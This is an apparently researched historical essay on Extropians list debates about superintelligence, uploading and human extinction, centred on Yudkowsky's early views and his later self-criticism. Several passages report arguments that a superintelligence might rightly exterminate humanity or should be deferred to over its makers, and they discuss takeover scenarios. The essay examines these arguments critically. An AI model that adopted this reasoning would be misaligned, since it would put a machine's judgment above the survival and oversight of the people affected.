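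Den Otter also rejected the single coin. He argued that people can outwit other uploads or make deals with them, but that a mere human can do neither with a superhuman AI. He expected several Powers of similar strength to deter one another, as nuclear states do. If that gave him a 70 per cent chance of survival after uploading, and the yearly risk were 1 per cent, uploading would come out ahead, at 54 per cent to 48. With a yearly risk of 10 per cent, it would still be far behind, at 5 per cent to 30.

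In this comparison, den Otter can't escape the war by going to space, because Yudkowsky rated the chance of a working Mars colony as effectively zero. Yudkowsky also asked why he should help build one if only den Otter was going to transcend. Delaying AI would require other people's cooperation too, since it takes only one team to build it. Den Otter favored delay at almost any cost, but he suggested a modest way to pursue it, in which private individuals would contact the leading AI scientists and their funders and explain that the research might wipe out *homo sapiens*.

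### What their wishes did to their forecasts

By late 2026 nobody had fought a nanotechnological war or built the weapons for one. No AI had improved itself into a superintelligence by 2020 or in the six years after. The dates of 2003 and 2006 were only the earliest that Yudkowsky thought possible, so they aren't failed predictions, and 2040 is still to come. He was right that AI would advance much faster than uploading. But his argument for hurrying depended mostly on the war, which he got wrong. Den Otter also got his dates wrong when he thought in 1998 that moving to space was "surely quite feasible in a decade or two".

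Yudkowsky had thought about how wishes bias a forecast. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) proposed that a good philosophy contradicts its owner's wishes. He had once been sure that the Powers would be ethical and that he would therefore survive and become one, but he now found this belief "suspiciously malleable to my own desires". He still expected them to be ethical but accepted that they might take people apart for spare atoms. He believed he could weigh the arguments calmly because his commitment to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities varied between 0 and 90 per cent.

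Giving up a comforting belief removes one source of error, but the belief that replaces it can still be wrong. Yudkowsky looked for bias mainly in his hope of surviving, but he had other hopes that could also have biased him. He told Hughes that he had grown up knowing he was a genius who could be part of something big, and said that this personal drama no longer mattered to him. But his estimates of the war, of uploading and of Mars all implied that the world urgently needed a seed AI, which was what he wanted to write. *The Plan to Singularity* set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for finishing one before nanotechnology arrived. This doesn't prove that ambition influenced his dates. In August 1999 he said that if uploading were due before AI he would be "a big uploading fan" and treat AI as a toy, which he would have been unlikely to say if he only wanted to write an AI.

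In March 2000 Yudkowsky reopened the argument with den Otter, and each accused the other of bias. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) said that den Otter was prejudiced against AIs. He proposed a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as a kind of operating system for the world, let everyone upload and stop them from harming one another. When den Otter asked who would monitor it, Yudkowsky replied that den Otter wanted to be in the driver's seat "even if it kills you". He compared this to the War on Drugs, a forceful policy that he said people like because it looks like control.

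This diagnosis fits part of den Otter's position well. He demanded guarantees from an AI that he didn't demand from himself, and he didn't worry about nanotechnology, which he called fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people. But control can also affect the odds, as it does for someone who drives rather than ride with a stranger who may be drunk. Whether den Otter's preference was a bias depends on whether he would have kept it after learning that it lowered his chances. He said that he liked "the illusion of continuity" with his future self and would accept only a solution that respected it, even if that was an irrational prejudice. To that extent he was stating what he valued rather than making a forecasting error.

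Den Otter then asked where Yudkowsky had found his figures of 30 per cent for AI and 0.1 per cent for uploading. Yudkowsky had pulled the first "out of thin air", and the second followed from assuming a group of a thousand with one winner. He later defended a range of 10 to 70 per cent for AI, arguing that anyone who went below 10 would have to be more than 90 per cent sure either that superintelligences adopt hostile goals or that nobody can give them stable ones. But a low estimate doesn't require such confidence. If success takes four independent steps, each with an even chance, the total is about 6 per cent. Den Otter nevertheless accepted the range, remarking that a patient with such odds would want his cryonics team standing by at the hospital. He then gave uploading the same range, with little more evidence.

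Yudkowsky said he would forget about the Singularity if he had to, and told den Otter that if continuity was an irrational prejudice, he should let it go. Den Otter asked why love of the Singularity wasn't another such prejudice, attached to Yudkowsky's pleasure centres. A bystander, Xiaoguang Li, thought both sides' logic was nearly flawless but their premises rested on emotion. This fits the dispute over continuity but not the one over dates, which were ordinary claims about technology that either man could have checked with engineers. Lyle Burkhead, another critic on the list, had told them the year before that they were as far out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. He also quoted Sandberg's milder complaint that if somebody has a new technology, others are probably close behind, which makes a single all-conquering Power less likely.

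### Offers of self-sacrifice

Den Otter wouldn't have been satisfied even if an uploaded copy of him lived on in his place. Yudkowsky, by contrast, repeatedly said that he would give up his life. In December 1996, replying to somebody who had denounced the "cult of self-sacrifice", he wrote that the only reason he was still here was to serve humanity. By September 1998 he was willing to accept a painful death as his only reward for serving the Singularity. He remained willing to sacrifice himself when his cause changed from humanity to the Singularity, which suggests that this willingness didn't come from the argument for superintelligence.

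On the same day in March 1999 that he appealed to den Otter's self-interest, Yudkowsky told Lorrey that superintelligences might have a reason to keep humans alive if exterminating them would somehow scare other species away from creating superintelligences of their own. In that case, he said, he would kill himself to free his share of the resources, unless even his suicide would put the other species off.

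Nine months later Kate Riley asked Yudkowsky whether he would fight an AI that decided humanity should not exist. He replied that he would willingly give his life for the greatest good. He thought resistance couldn't succeed. If it somehow did, he would grow more intelligent over trillions of subjective years until he understood that the AI had been right, and would then kill himself and restore it. This prediction assumes that all sufficiently intelligent minds reach the same values. If they don't, he might still be glad that he had won.

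A person who is ready to die for a cause shows how much it means to him, but not whether it is worth dying for. When Yudkowsky said he might accept a scoured Earth followed by transcendence, den Otter suspected a familiar motive. He asked whether Yudkowsky would be at peace with his own death as long as his "brainchild" lived, and called that "traditional". Yudkowsky also had no authority to offer other people's lives, yet in one sentence of the September post he accepted a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the entire human race. Hughes, who didn't mind being called selfish, had included Yudkowsky in his list of people whose continued existence he cared about.

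## The January 2001 quarrel over calm talk of human extinction

When Den Otter and Yudkowsky argued about who would survive the Singularity, their readers were used to the subject. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, another member of the Extropians list, asked how such talk sounds to everybody else. He thought many people would say that anyone who can contemplate the end of the human race with detachment "must be a bit of a monster". The replies, which came within a day, show how list members saw their own feelings and other people's.

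### Bill Joy's article

The outsider Fehlinger had in mind was Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the cover story of *Wired* for April 2000, Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. Unlike nuclear bombs, these technologies might not require rare materials or the resources of a large government, and some of their products could copy themselves. In *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), The Register identified destructive self-replication as his main concern and complained that sensationalists had seized on a passage he quoted from the Unabomber. Joy wanted scientists to practice what he called relinquishment, voluntarily giving up the most dangerous research.

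Some extropians reacted before they had read the article. One member called it "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and found it strange only that someone like Joy had written it. More, who also hadn't read it, offered to pass members' criticisms on to Joy. On 13 March M. E. Smith predicted that many on the list would disagree with Joy's view that the end of humanity "can and should be prevented". More published his answer, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), in May. He accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on these technologies, and of slighting people who had considered them deeply. A press release he posted, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), added that relinquishment was unethical and would not help people survive.

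### Extinction as a dip in a curve

The January thread began when Damien Broderick quoted another worried technologist, Stewart Brand, who had called the Singularity "a frightening prospect for humanity" and hoped to avoid it by warning people early. Broderick commented, "Somehow, I don't think he gets it." After an exchange about whether extropians were too optimistic, Fehlinger wrote that some things members discussed calmly would horrify most people. He gave the example of Yudkowsky, who he said had often declared that humanity's ultimate fate was of no consequence as long as people survived long enough to create a superintelligence. Fehlinger suspected that this attitude was part of what gave people like Joy "the willies".

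The previous summer, Fehlinger had heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue that progress is exponential. On Kurzweil's graph of economic growth, the Great Depression was a visible glitch that later growth more than made up for. Fehlinger imagined a similar graph, drawn long after machines had exterminated humanity, on which the extermination might also be a barely visible glitch. The minds that filled the solar system by then might care no more about the loss of several billion human brains than a society that wants cars cares about traffic deaths, or a person about a few dead cells.

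Suppose machines do as much computing as all human brains together, and their capacity doubles every year. If every human died, total capacity would fall by half and return to its earlier level a year later. The drop would be far smaller on de Garis's figures. Six billion brains at 10¹⁶ bits per second each come to 6 × 10²⁵, less than one part in 10²⁶ of the 10⁵² that a single asteroid-sized artilect would reach.

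A graph like this can be accurate and still leave out what people most want to know, because it shows how much capacity exists but not whose it is. People who die in an extermination get nothing from the growth that follows, whereas many people who lost their jobs in the Depression lived to find new ones, and drivers who accept the risk of a crash also get to drive.

### Meat or metal

Finney replied less than five hours later that it didn't matter much whether our descendants are "meat or metal". Using a comparison from Moravec, he asked why people who accept dying and leaving children behind should be horrified to die and leave machines. He wrote that evolution and culture have conditioned people's strong instincts, so they see a baby as a cute little creature and a robot as "a soulless monstrosity". But he thought it was "surely possible to free ourselves for a moment from these prejudices"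 and see how similar the two are.

Fehlinger had written about war and extermination, and Finney replied with the example of parents dying in the ordinary way. Somebody who felt nothing for babies could still object to machines killing several billion people, so calling the horror a prejudice doesn't answer Fehlinger. The charge of prejudice works better against people who would mind even a peaceful succession. If they say that only thought and happiness matter, but would still prefer a being made of flesh to one made of metal when both think and are equally happy, they are prejudiced by their own standard. But a parent who prefers a baby to a robot of 2001 isn't necessarily judging by the material, because the baby has feelings and the robot gave no sign of any.

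Finney also thought that most people who scorned the extropians had never considered the issues deeply, and that more would be persuaded once they heard the argument. He acknowledged that some people hear it and still disagree. Fehlinger was one of them, although he had been reading about the obsolescence of man since childhood.

On 17 January, the science fiction writer Charlie Stross explained the same fear without appealing to instinct. He wrote that most people want security, and that change on this scale would affect them much as a major war does. They can expect to live about seventy years and may need twenty or thirty of them to raise children, buy a house and become socially secure, so he called resisting change in an unknown direction "a rational response". He expected the resistance to shrink as people got used to each new technology, as they had with test-tube babies, and thought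 they would stop fearing cloning around the time vets began offering to clone elderly pets.

Finney relied on argument to change people's minds, and Stross on experience. But experience can't change minds about extinction, because people can't see it turn out well several times beforehand.

Stross doubted that humans would have to disappear. He had told Fehlinger the day before that new technologies rarely destroy old ones and usually push them into a niche, as the cinema "downsized" the theatre. He would be "somewhat surprised and offended" by a Singularitarian who required the human species to get out of the way rather than politely offering to coexist. Moravec had come close to making that demand when he advised people to bow out once they could no longer contribute. The comparison with the theatre isn't very reassuring, because theatres survive when people still buy tickets, while humans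 would keep their niche only if the machines wanted them there or couldn't remove them.

Samantha Atkins didn't see why anyone should be called cold-blooded for working toward a "metamorphosis of humanity into something that transcends humanity". She thought the label especially unfair if the "stay-at-homes" had room to do as they wished, "outside of stopping those who see things differently". But if the project endangers the stay-at-homes, they may need the freedom to stop it more than any other.

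### Optimism

Stross and More had been arguing about optimism since 15 January. Stross had found unbounded techno-optimism in the Extropian Principles. More replied that the Principles had once included "Boundless Expansion" but never boundless optimism. He said the institute had at first mostly pointed out the good possibilities, partly because somebody had to, but had since shifted toward discussing risks, and he cited its conferences and its responses to Joy. He refused to apologise for being "primarily optimistic" in a culture that considers death and human stupidity inevitable and even desirable.

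Stross admitted that he had last read the principles about 10⁸ seconds (a little over three years) earlier. More had a point about the wording, since the only optimism in his 1999 definition of extropy was "practical optimism". Stross didn't expect the argument to end, because intelligent, well-meaning people can start from the same problem and reach radically different conclusions, and what one group considers rational may look like lunacy to another.

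Yudkowsky said nobody could accuse him of pure optimism, since he took pride in pointing out any "ominous cloud of doom" he spotted first. He blamed lazy reporters for the idea that extropianism was a cult. Two weeks earlier, the list had discussed a *Chicago Tribune* article that compared its members to religious mystics.

None of this answered Fehlinger's worry. More was defending people who talk calmly about extinction because they think it unlikely, while Fehlinger was worried about people who talk calmly about it because they expect it and don't mind.

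### What Yudkowsky said had never changed

Another member, Dale Johnstone, defended Yudkowsky. He was sure that Yudkowsky had meant "human-ness" by "humanity", and that he did care about the people living now. Yudkowsky thanked him for putting it perfectly. He then listed three points that had stayed the same since he first heard the word "Singularity": one of the main moral reasons for the Singularity was to stop the deaths of 150,000 people a day, there was "no conflict of interest between humanity and the Singularity", and people should get rid of any parts of human-ness that turned out to be a bad idea.

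He also listed how his views had changed. His default assumption had moved from objective morality to Friendly AI, an AI designed to be and remain benevolent to humans. He now believed that individuals could opt out of the Singularity, and that making a superintelligence friendly might take extra effort. He had moved the expected date from 2025 to 2008.

The first two of his constant points don't match what he wrote in December 1998. He accepted then that exterminating humanity might be ethically correct, and he put the Singularity ahead of humanity, a ranking that matters only if the two can conflict. He had also told Bostrom that any date within the next thousand years or so would be morally acceptable. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 billion people would die in a thousand years.

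The claim about conflicts of interest can be read as true for both dates, but in different senses. On Yudkowsky's 1998 view, nobody should want humans protected if protecting them was wrong, so humanity couldn't have a legitimate conflicting interest. By 2001 he meant that programmers could build a machine under which living people would be safe. The difference would matter a great deal to someone hoping to stay alive. The 2001 version is also conditional, because if friendliness takes effort, a superintelligence whose makers didn't make that effort could easily be in conflict with humanity.

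Johnstone's distinction is useful because "humanity" can mean the people now alive, the species, or a set of traits. A woman who edits jealousy out of her mind loses a human trait but is still alive. But extermination means killing people rather than removing traits, so the distinction can't explain away the 1998 remarks.

Fehlinger answered that he had been paraphrasing from memory but had read Yudkowsky's web articles "with some attention" since 1997. He was almost sure Yudkowsky had told rational people in them to side with the superintelligence in any apparent conflict, "because it will know best". He said he hadn't meant that Yudkowsky was a monster, and apologised in case he had overlooked newer positions, though his memory was better than the apology suggests.

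### Who was cold and who was emotional

Fehlinger did not share the public's reaction, and he portrayed the public as emotional and the extropians as only seeming cold to it. In the same post, he recalled mentioning Arthur C. Clarke's chapter "The Obsolescence of Man" to his sixth-grade class in 1963 or 1964. His teacher reacted with scorn, anger and, he thought, fear, and told the class that cybernetic organisms and personal immortality were hogwash. He was a little disappointed that nobody else in the class was reading such things. He wrote that most people still get "the screaming meemies" at the universe modern science describes, and that it might be neither possible nor desirable to "candy-coat this stuff for the masses".

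Calling somebody cold-blooded is no argument against their forecast, since the tone in which people discuss machines doesn't change how dangerous the machines will be. The charge is more relevant to whether that person should be trusted. If the builders of a superintelligence don't care whether the rest of humanity survives, other people have good reason to doubt that they will be careful. Joy wanted scientists to restrain themselves voluntarily, which depends entirely on what they care about. But calm alone is poor evidence of indifference, since a surgeon can be calm and still care very much whether the patient lives.

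When Finney used the words "instinct" and "prejudice", he was explaining away other people's objections instead of answering them. If horror at extinction comes from evolution and a lack of reflection, someone who doesn't feel it can wait for the others to get over it, without asking whether they have reasons. The member who called Joy's article Luddite stuff had also avoided considering Joy's reasons. More's remark that most people are "doggedly pessimistic" about ageing and death is similar, though he at least went on to argue with Joy.

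Nobody in the thread wanted to seem cold. Atkins rejected the word, and Yudkowsky replied with the number of lives he hoped to save. In 1998 he had been proud that his goal came from logic and not from wishes, but he now defended himself by appealing to compassion. Even on a list where members could call a preference for flesh a prejudice, people evidently expected one another to care about the living.

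### Carrico and the charge of false transcendence

Stross later recommended a much harsher critic, Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric. In a blurb on Carrico's blog, Amor Mundi, Stross called the blog "an essential reality check" for people too entranced by transhumanism. Carrico attacked what he called superlative talk about technology. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) argued that believing technology will make people godlike is fundamentally undemocratic. He compared such hopes to theology, in which God's infinite attributes conflict with one another.

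Carrico thought that transhumanists were both too emotional and too detached. In a passage reprinted in the P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he wrote that superlative talk feeds on passions that disruptive change already arouses, "panic from mistaken impotence, greed for mistaken omnipotence". In a post forwarded in *Fwd: trashing transhumanism* (2009), he described how identifying with an imagined future leads to "an ambivalent dis-identification with their worldly peers". The two charges are compatible, because someone can be so excited about the people of the future that he loses interest in his neighbours. It's unclear how many transhumanists this describes. In the January thread, it doesn't fit Stross, who sympathised with people paying for a house, or Atkins, who wanted room for the stay-at-homes.

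The transhumanist Giulio Prisco replied with the article "In Defense of Superlativity", and Carrico answered in Amor Mundi (2007) under the heading "Giulio Prisco's Defense of Superlative Nonsense". Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, agreed with Carrico in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009) that superlative claims are nonsensical and do practical harm, but denied that transhumanism depends on them.

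A commenter who signed as "Utilitarian" gave the most careful reply, under one of Carrico's 2007 posts. He conceded that "immortality" is radically unlikely and that some enthusiasts had been visibly wrong about AI for years. He answered the comparison with religion by noting that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics from similar motives, but only antibiotics work, so a critic has to examine the claims themselves. Another commenter replied that nobody inside the movement could do this impartially, because it was a cult. He recalled that in 2004 a member of SL4 had reproached himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to code an AI, and that nobody on the list seemed to find this outrageous. He wouldn't look up the post, so the story rests on his memory. Utilitarian agreed that a lone amateur had almost no chance of success, but named nine people in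 the movement, from Kurzweil to Moravec, and said they substantially criticized one another's ideas, which is unusual in a cult with a guru.

The same critic quoted Bertrand Russell's rule that when being wrong would be "utterly disastrous", people should act only on what is probably true. Utilitarian objected that this would rule out nearly all political action, since one person's chance of changing a policy is closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. The objection misses Russell's point, because his example was burning heretics, where a mistaken belief kills someone, whereas a campaigner who fails to change a policy has usually wasted only some time.

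### James Hughes on millennial thinking

James Hughes, a sociologist and a director of the World Transhumanist Association (not the Paul Hughes who argued on the Extropians list), made the religious comparison from inside the movement. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced with a perfect one. He identified four biases that come with it, two of which are expecting too good or too bad an outcome. The other two are fatalism, the belief that nothing one does matters, and messianism, the belief that one's own group or project has a unique role in saving the world.

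Hughes applied this to both sides. He classed Joy's article as apocalyptic and Kurzweil's predictions as utopian, and noted that both men agreed on which technologies were coming and roughly when. He saw Moravec's *Robot* as a secular version of the Christian story in which the faithful ascend and the rest are left behind. Fehlinger had remembered the book correctly, despite Atkins's doubts. In the passage Hughes quoted, Moravec wrote that an entity that can't keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten".

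According to Hughes, most Singularitarians angrily rejected the comparison and insisted they relied solely on scientific extrapolation. He didn't think a resemblance to religion proved them wrong. He wrote that fear was entirely warranted in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that millennial anxiety probably helped persuade governments and companies to fix their computers before the year 2000. He recommended a kind of cognitive therapy in which people ask whether they are ignoring evidence against their hopes or fears. Signs of trouble include habitually dismissing politics and dividing the world into friends and enemies of the Singularity. The early talk of Luddites in the reaction to Joy rather resembles the second sign.

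Hughes also cited the technology writer Kevin Kelly's suggestion that most people who predict that machines will let them transcend death choose a date within their own expected lifespan, so they may be biased by hope. Yudkowsky's dates of 2025 and 2008 both fit this pattern, but he was only 21 when he gave them, so most dates anyone took seriously would have fitted too.

The transhumanist Cannon (2008) welcomed the criticism in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, calling the chapter excellent and translating the four dangers into Mormon terms. He argued, for example, that believers should counter fatalism by reading dark prophecies as warnings to act on. More recent research supports Hughes's worry about fatalism, at least for religious believers. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, described a study of how apocalyptic beliefs affect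 responses to dangers such as climate change and AI. People who thought that divine forces control the apocalypse were less likely to support preventive measures, according to UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Belief in an unstoppable Singularity may or may not have the same effect.

### Torres and the people who might never exist

The philosopher Émile Torres used to be a transhumanist, for reasons Hughes would have considered fatalist. In an interview with the writer R. U. Sirius, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Torres and Sirius, 2023), Torres recalled thinking that opposing the technologies was pointless because they were inevitable. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later grouped transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on their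 argument that these movements descend from eugenics and, like Christianity, set utopia against apocalypse. The paper adds that the humanity they promise to save leaves out Black and marginalised people.

In the interview, Torres objected mainly to how these movements value extinction. Most people think it would be terrible because everyone would die. Torres said that Bostrom's idea of existential risk made lost potential the main harm, so that the deaths of eight billion people are very bad but all the future lives that never happen are far worse. Sirius's introduction quotes a calculation of Bostrom's that Torres often cites. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is then worth:

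10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

The quoted text gives this as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is ten billion times lower than the correct figure of 10³⁰. With either figure, a tiny change in the odds outweighs the lives of everyone now alive.

Fehlinger worried about people who didn't mind extinction, whereas Torres worries about people who mind it enormously, but mainly for the sake of others who don't exist yet. Both complaints involve a total that doesn't distinguish whose lives it contains. If machines replaced humanity and went on to create the 10⁵² lives, the deaths of eight billion people would hardly change the sum, just as they would hardly show on Fehlinger's graph. Somebody who uses the sum needn't be indifferent to living people, since each of them counts as much as anyone else, but the others outnumber them.

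Torres thought that transhumanists hadn't always reasoned this way. At first, Torres said, they wanted a posthuman civilisation largely because they hoped to live in it for ever, and the emphasis moved to the far future in the 2000s as they realised how large it could be. The argument between Yudkowsky and den Otter only partly fits this account, because although den Otter wanted to live for ever, Yudkowsky was already offering to die for the Singularity in 1998.

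Sirius, who had edited the transhumanist magazine *h+*, replied that when he worked there, around 2007 to 2010, hardly anyone talked about sacrificing almost everybody to imaginary future people. People talked mostly about living longer. He knew Goertzel as a humanist who wanted to lift everybody up, and many of the others as ordinary liberals. Torres accepted this, but said that the acronym was meant to "gesture at the worst aspects" of the movements, and that these aspects had become the most influential. Because the label picks out the worst aspects, it can't show what most members think, so Torres's case depends on who has influence.

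Other critics accuse people who worry about extinction of caring too little about present harms. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports the view that elites dwell on existential risk because AI is unlikely to harm them "unless everyone else on the planet does first". That might explain why elites choose the subject, but they could neglect present harms and still be right about the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that the case against such worries had appeared mostly in the media, and that hardly any scholarly publications had developed it rigorously.

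## How Yudkowsky came to see his own detachment as a bias

Yudkowsky later became one of the harshest critics of his early views. In blog posts from September 2008, he described how he had argued himself into plans for a machine that would have wiped out humanity for nothing. He had once presented his case for superintelligence as pure logic, free of evolved attachments, but by 2008 he thought that a love of intelligence had helped lead him to it. His writings from 1999 to 2001 show him partway through the change, and his later account can be checked against them.

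### Hope for humans and deference to machines

In *Dreams of Transcendence*, an email of 9 September, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he wanted to serve the ultimate good, but hoped it would turn out to be endless growth for every human being, a future he called the Apotheosis. He also quoted his own comic song, in which nanotechnology builds the listener a paradise and then turns it into goo, and told readers to guess which future he preferred.

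The description of the Apotheosis reappears almost word for word in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000), his attempt to set out what Singularitarians have in common. An archived copy is dated 1 January 2000 and marked as revised on 19 April 2001, so some of its wording may be later than the first version, but the email shows that this passage goes back to 1999.

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky accepted that the Apotheosis might be impossible. Superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up for spare atoms. He wrote that the machines might be right to do so, and that in that case people who understood the issues would agree and commit suicide. He refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against the ultimate good, but he would choose the Apotheosis if no ultimate good existed.

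This hope mostly couldn't affect what he did, because he still left it to a superintelligence to find out whether people ought to live. His fondness for people mattered only if there was no ultimate good. In that case, a machine couldn't discover that it ought to spare them, and somebody would have to build that preference into it.

Yudkowsky also considered what he called the "Shiva-Singularity", in which everyone knows that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He thought all of humanity might still share the goal of creating one, since dying to create something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He much preferred the Apotheosis, but advised readers to think openly about the worse possibility, because doing so would remove much of its "scare power" and make them more confident futurists.

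Facing a frightening possibility can improve a forecast if fear was keeping someone from considering it. But a thought may also stop being frightening merely because it is familiar, which leaves the person more confident but no more accurate. Yudkowsky's version also made the comforting assumption that the deaths would lead to "something better", so it prepared readers for a noble extinction but not for one that achieved nothing.

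He did insist that Singularitarians share the fate of other people. Under the principle he called Globalism, a Singularitarian could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity only if she believed it would exterminate her too. He called anyone who expected the first uploaded person to win everything, and wanted to be that person, a "posthumanist" rather than a Singularitarian. He named nobody, but the description fits den Otter fairly well. Yudkowsky made the rule part of the definition because he feared that people who wanted a private Singularity would hijack the idea, and that others would then correctly call Singularitarians Nazis.

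Globalism rules out profiting from other people's destruction, but it doesn't protect them from being destroyed. Airline passengers would want a say in a dangerous route even though the pilot would die with them in a crash.

### Anthropomorphism

Two months after revising the *Principles*, Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length account of how to design a Friendly AI. He defined friendliness by a machine's behavior, which should benefit humans and not harm them, rather than by whether the machine has anything like human friendship inside. One of his short summaries of friendliness included eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

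Yudkowsky began with the stories people tell about AI. Some imagine machines as enemies and fear a revolution, while others imagine allies who may betray them or comrades whose affection may not last. He traced all these stories to human social instincts, which he traced in turn to evolution. In his view, people who expect an AI to be selfish or to rebel are anthropomorphizing it, or attributing human psychology to something that isn't human. In his section headings, he called selfishness an evolved trait and political rebellion by an AI an absurdity.

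Humans resent being exploited, plausibly because ancestors who put up with it left fewer descendants. A mind written from scratch doesn't have that history, so it won't have this resentment unless someone puts it there or training produces it. A forecaster who predicts a revolt therefore has to explain where the motive would come from, and it isn't enough to say that a human in the machine's position would revolt.

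This is a debunking argument about a forecast. It gives no reason to care less about the people a revolt would kill, and Yudkowsky wrote in the same work that "the future of humanity" was at stake. The argument also applies to hopes. In the *Principles*, he recalled having been sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, and that its ethics would take the form of kindness and love. He still thought it would probably be super-ethical, but he now called the form of its ethics unknown, because he saw that he had been attributing human feelings to the machine.

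Elsewhere in the *Principles*, he also used "anthropomorphic" to describe people's own traits. He wrote that people who keep a superintelligence in mind can classify more and more of their own personality as anthropomorphic, and then remove it, counteract it or make the best use of it. But a human trait in a human isn't a mistake. A woman who is fond of her sister is being anthropomorphic only if she expects a machine to feel the same. By using one word for both the trait and the mistake, Yudkowsky made it easy to go from correcting forecasts about machines to disowning one's own feelings.

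The charge of anthropomorphism also removes only some of the reasons to fear AI. Yudkowsky described a sceptic's scenario in which an AI, asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, turns the solar system into computing equipment and exterminates humanity in the process. This fear is among the least anthropomorphic, because the AI doesn't hate or envy anyone. Yudkowsky replied that the story is disturbing because everyone in the audience already knows that this would be unfriendly. If engineers could build a machine that fully understood the complexity behind that judgement, they might not need to compromise on its design. But a machine could understand what people would object to and still not care, and Bostrom's safeguards had the same gap.

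*Creating Friendly AI* still defers a good deal to the AI's judgment. Yudkowsky imagined a truly perfect Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, and would cope with discovering that the world needed something other than friendliness. But he now added that such an AI would still have to match people's intuitions about friendliness, "such as not killing off humans and so on". In the *Principles*, he had allowed that a superintelligence might be right to exterminate humanity. The final versions of the two texts are only two months apart, so he was probably still undecided between these views.

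### A cosmic argument for solidarity

In December 2001, Yudkowsky threatened to leave the Extropians list because some of its discussions made him feel sick. In *One humanity, all in the same boat*, Yudkowsky (2001) complained that members were passing off xenophobia as free speech, and said he could now see why outsiders kept describing transhumanism as Social Darwinism. He had grown up on science fiction that preached tolerance of aliens and treated humanity as a single faction. He thought that if people could learn to see uploads and AIs as being on their side, they would accept, without being preached to, that all humans are on the same side too.

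Yudkowsky's main argument was that differences between people look absurd from a cosmic perspective. If the whole world is worth a quadrillion dollars and an egalitarian superintelligence creates another quintillion, he wrote, the earlier distribution of wealth no longer matters. Shared equally among six billion people, a quintillion dollars comes to about 167 million each. Someone who started with 100,000 dollars would then be less than 0.1 per cent richer than someone who started with 1,000, though a billionaire would still have about seven times as much as either. He argued similarly that it hardly matters who has an IQ of 130 and who has 90 if both can have 180 in a few years.

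Fehlinger had used a distant viewpoint for the opposite purpose, imagining a graph on which the extermination of humanity is a barely visible glitch. Distance makes everything human look small, including quarrels between nations and the deaths of everyone in them, so it gives no basis for choosing which of these to disregard. Yudkowsky got solidarity from it because he already believed that each person's happiness counts equally, and he had assumed that the superintelligence would be egalitarian.

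Yudkowsky gave two reasons for tolerance that aren't fully consistent. In the science fiction he admired, a creature only had to be sentient to deserve tolerance. But he said that an American and an Indian programmer have equal worth because both are "evolved biological organisms", which a sentient machine isn't. The difference didn't matter in an argument against xenophobia among humans, but it would matter a great deal if the interests of humans and machines conflicted.

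### Nine posts about being wrong

In 2008, the year his chapter on cognitive biases appeared, Yudkowsky used *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with Hanson, to recount his past mistakes. The archive on GreaterWrong (2008) lists nine posts about them between 15 and 30 September. He wrote about his younger selves in the third person and labelled them by year, from Eliezer1995 to Eliezer2002.

The first post, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, is about his love of intelligence. When he questioned Judaism as a child, his parents told him that experience mattered more than logic, and he concluded that people who played down intelligence didn't understand it. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion and knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. He later decided that he had been in a "happy death spiral", in which admiring something leads people to believe more good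 things about it, which makes them admire it more. He had come to think that the speed of light would surely be no barrier to a superintelligence, and that such a mind would necessarily be moral.

Yudkowsky's evidence that intelligence produces morality was largely that he had used his own intelligence to work out a code of ethics. He expected a machine to share his conscience, which looks like the same anthropomorphism he found in the forecasts of people who expected it to share their resentments.

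In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, Yudkowsky added that he had deliberately refused to define intelligence. He had seen AI researchers define it as something easy to build, such as a theorem prover, and then claim success. His refusal kept him from settling for a toy system and led him to study neuroscience and psychology, but it also allowed sloppy reasoning. Without a definition, he could use "intelligence" to mean both the power to take stars apart and the wisdom to know whether to do so.

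Yudkowsky noticed early that his attachment to technology biased him. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalled a debate in 1997 or 1998 in which other enthusiasts said that defending against nanotechnology would be easy, and some spoke of unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon, and realised during the argument that the survival of intelligent life was at risk. He recalled telling himself that he must have been "too emotionally attached" to the technology's benefits and had flinched from the thought of extinction. This diagnosis was correct, but it changed little about his plans. He already intended to build AI as fast as possible, and now he had a new reason, which was to build it before nanotechnology arrived.

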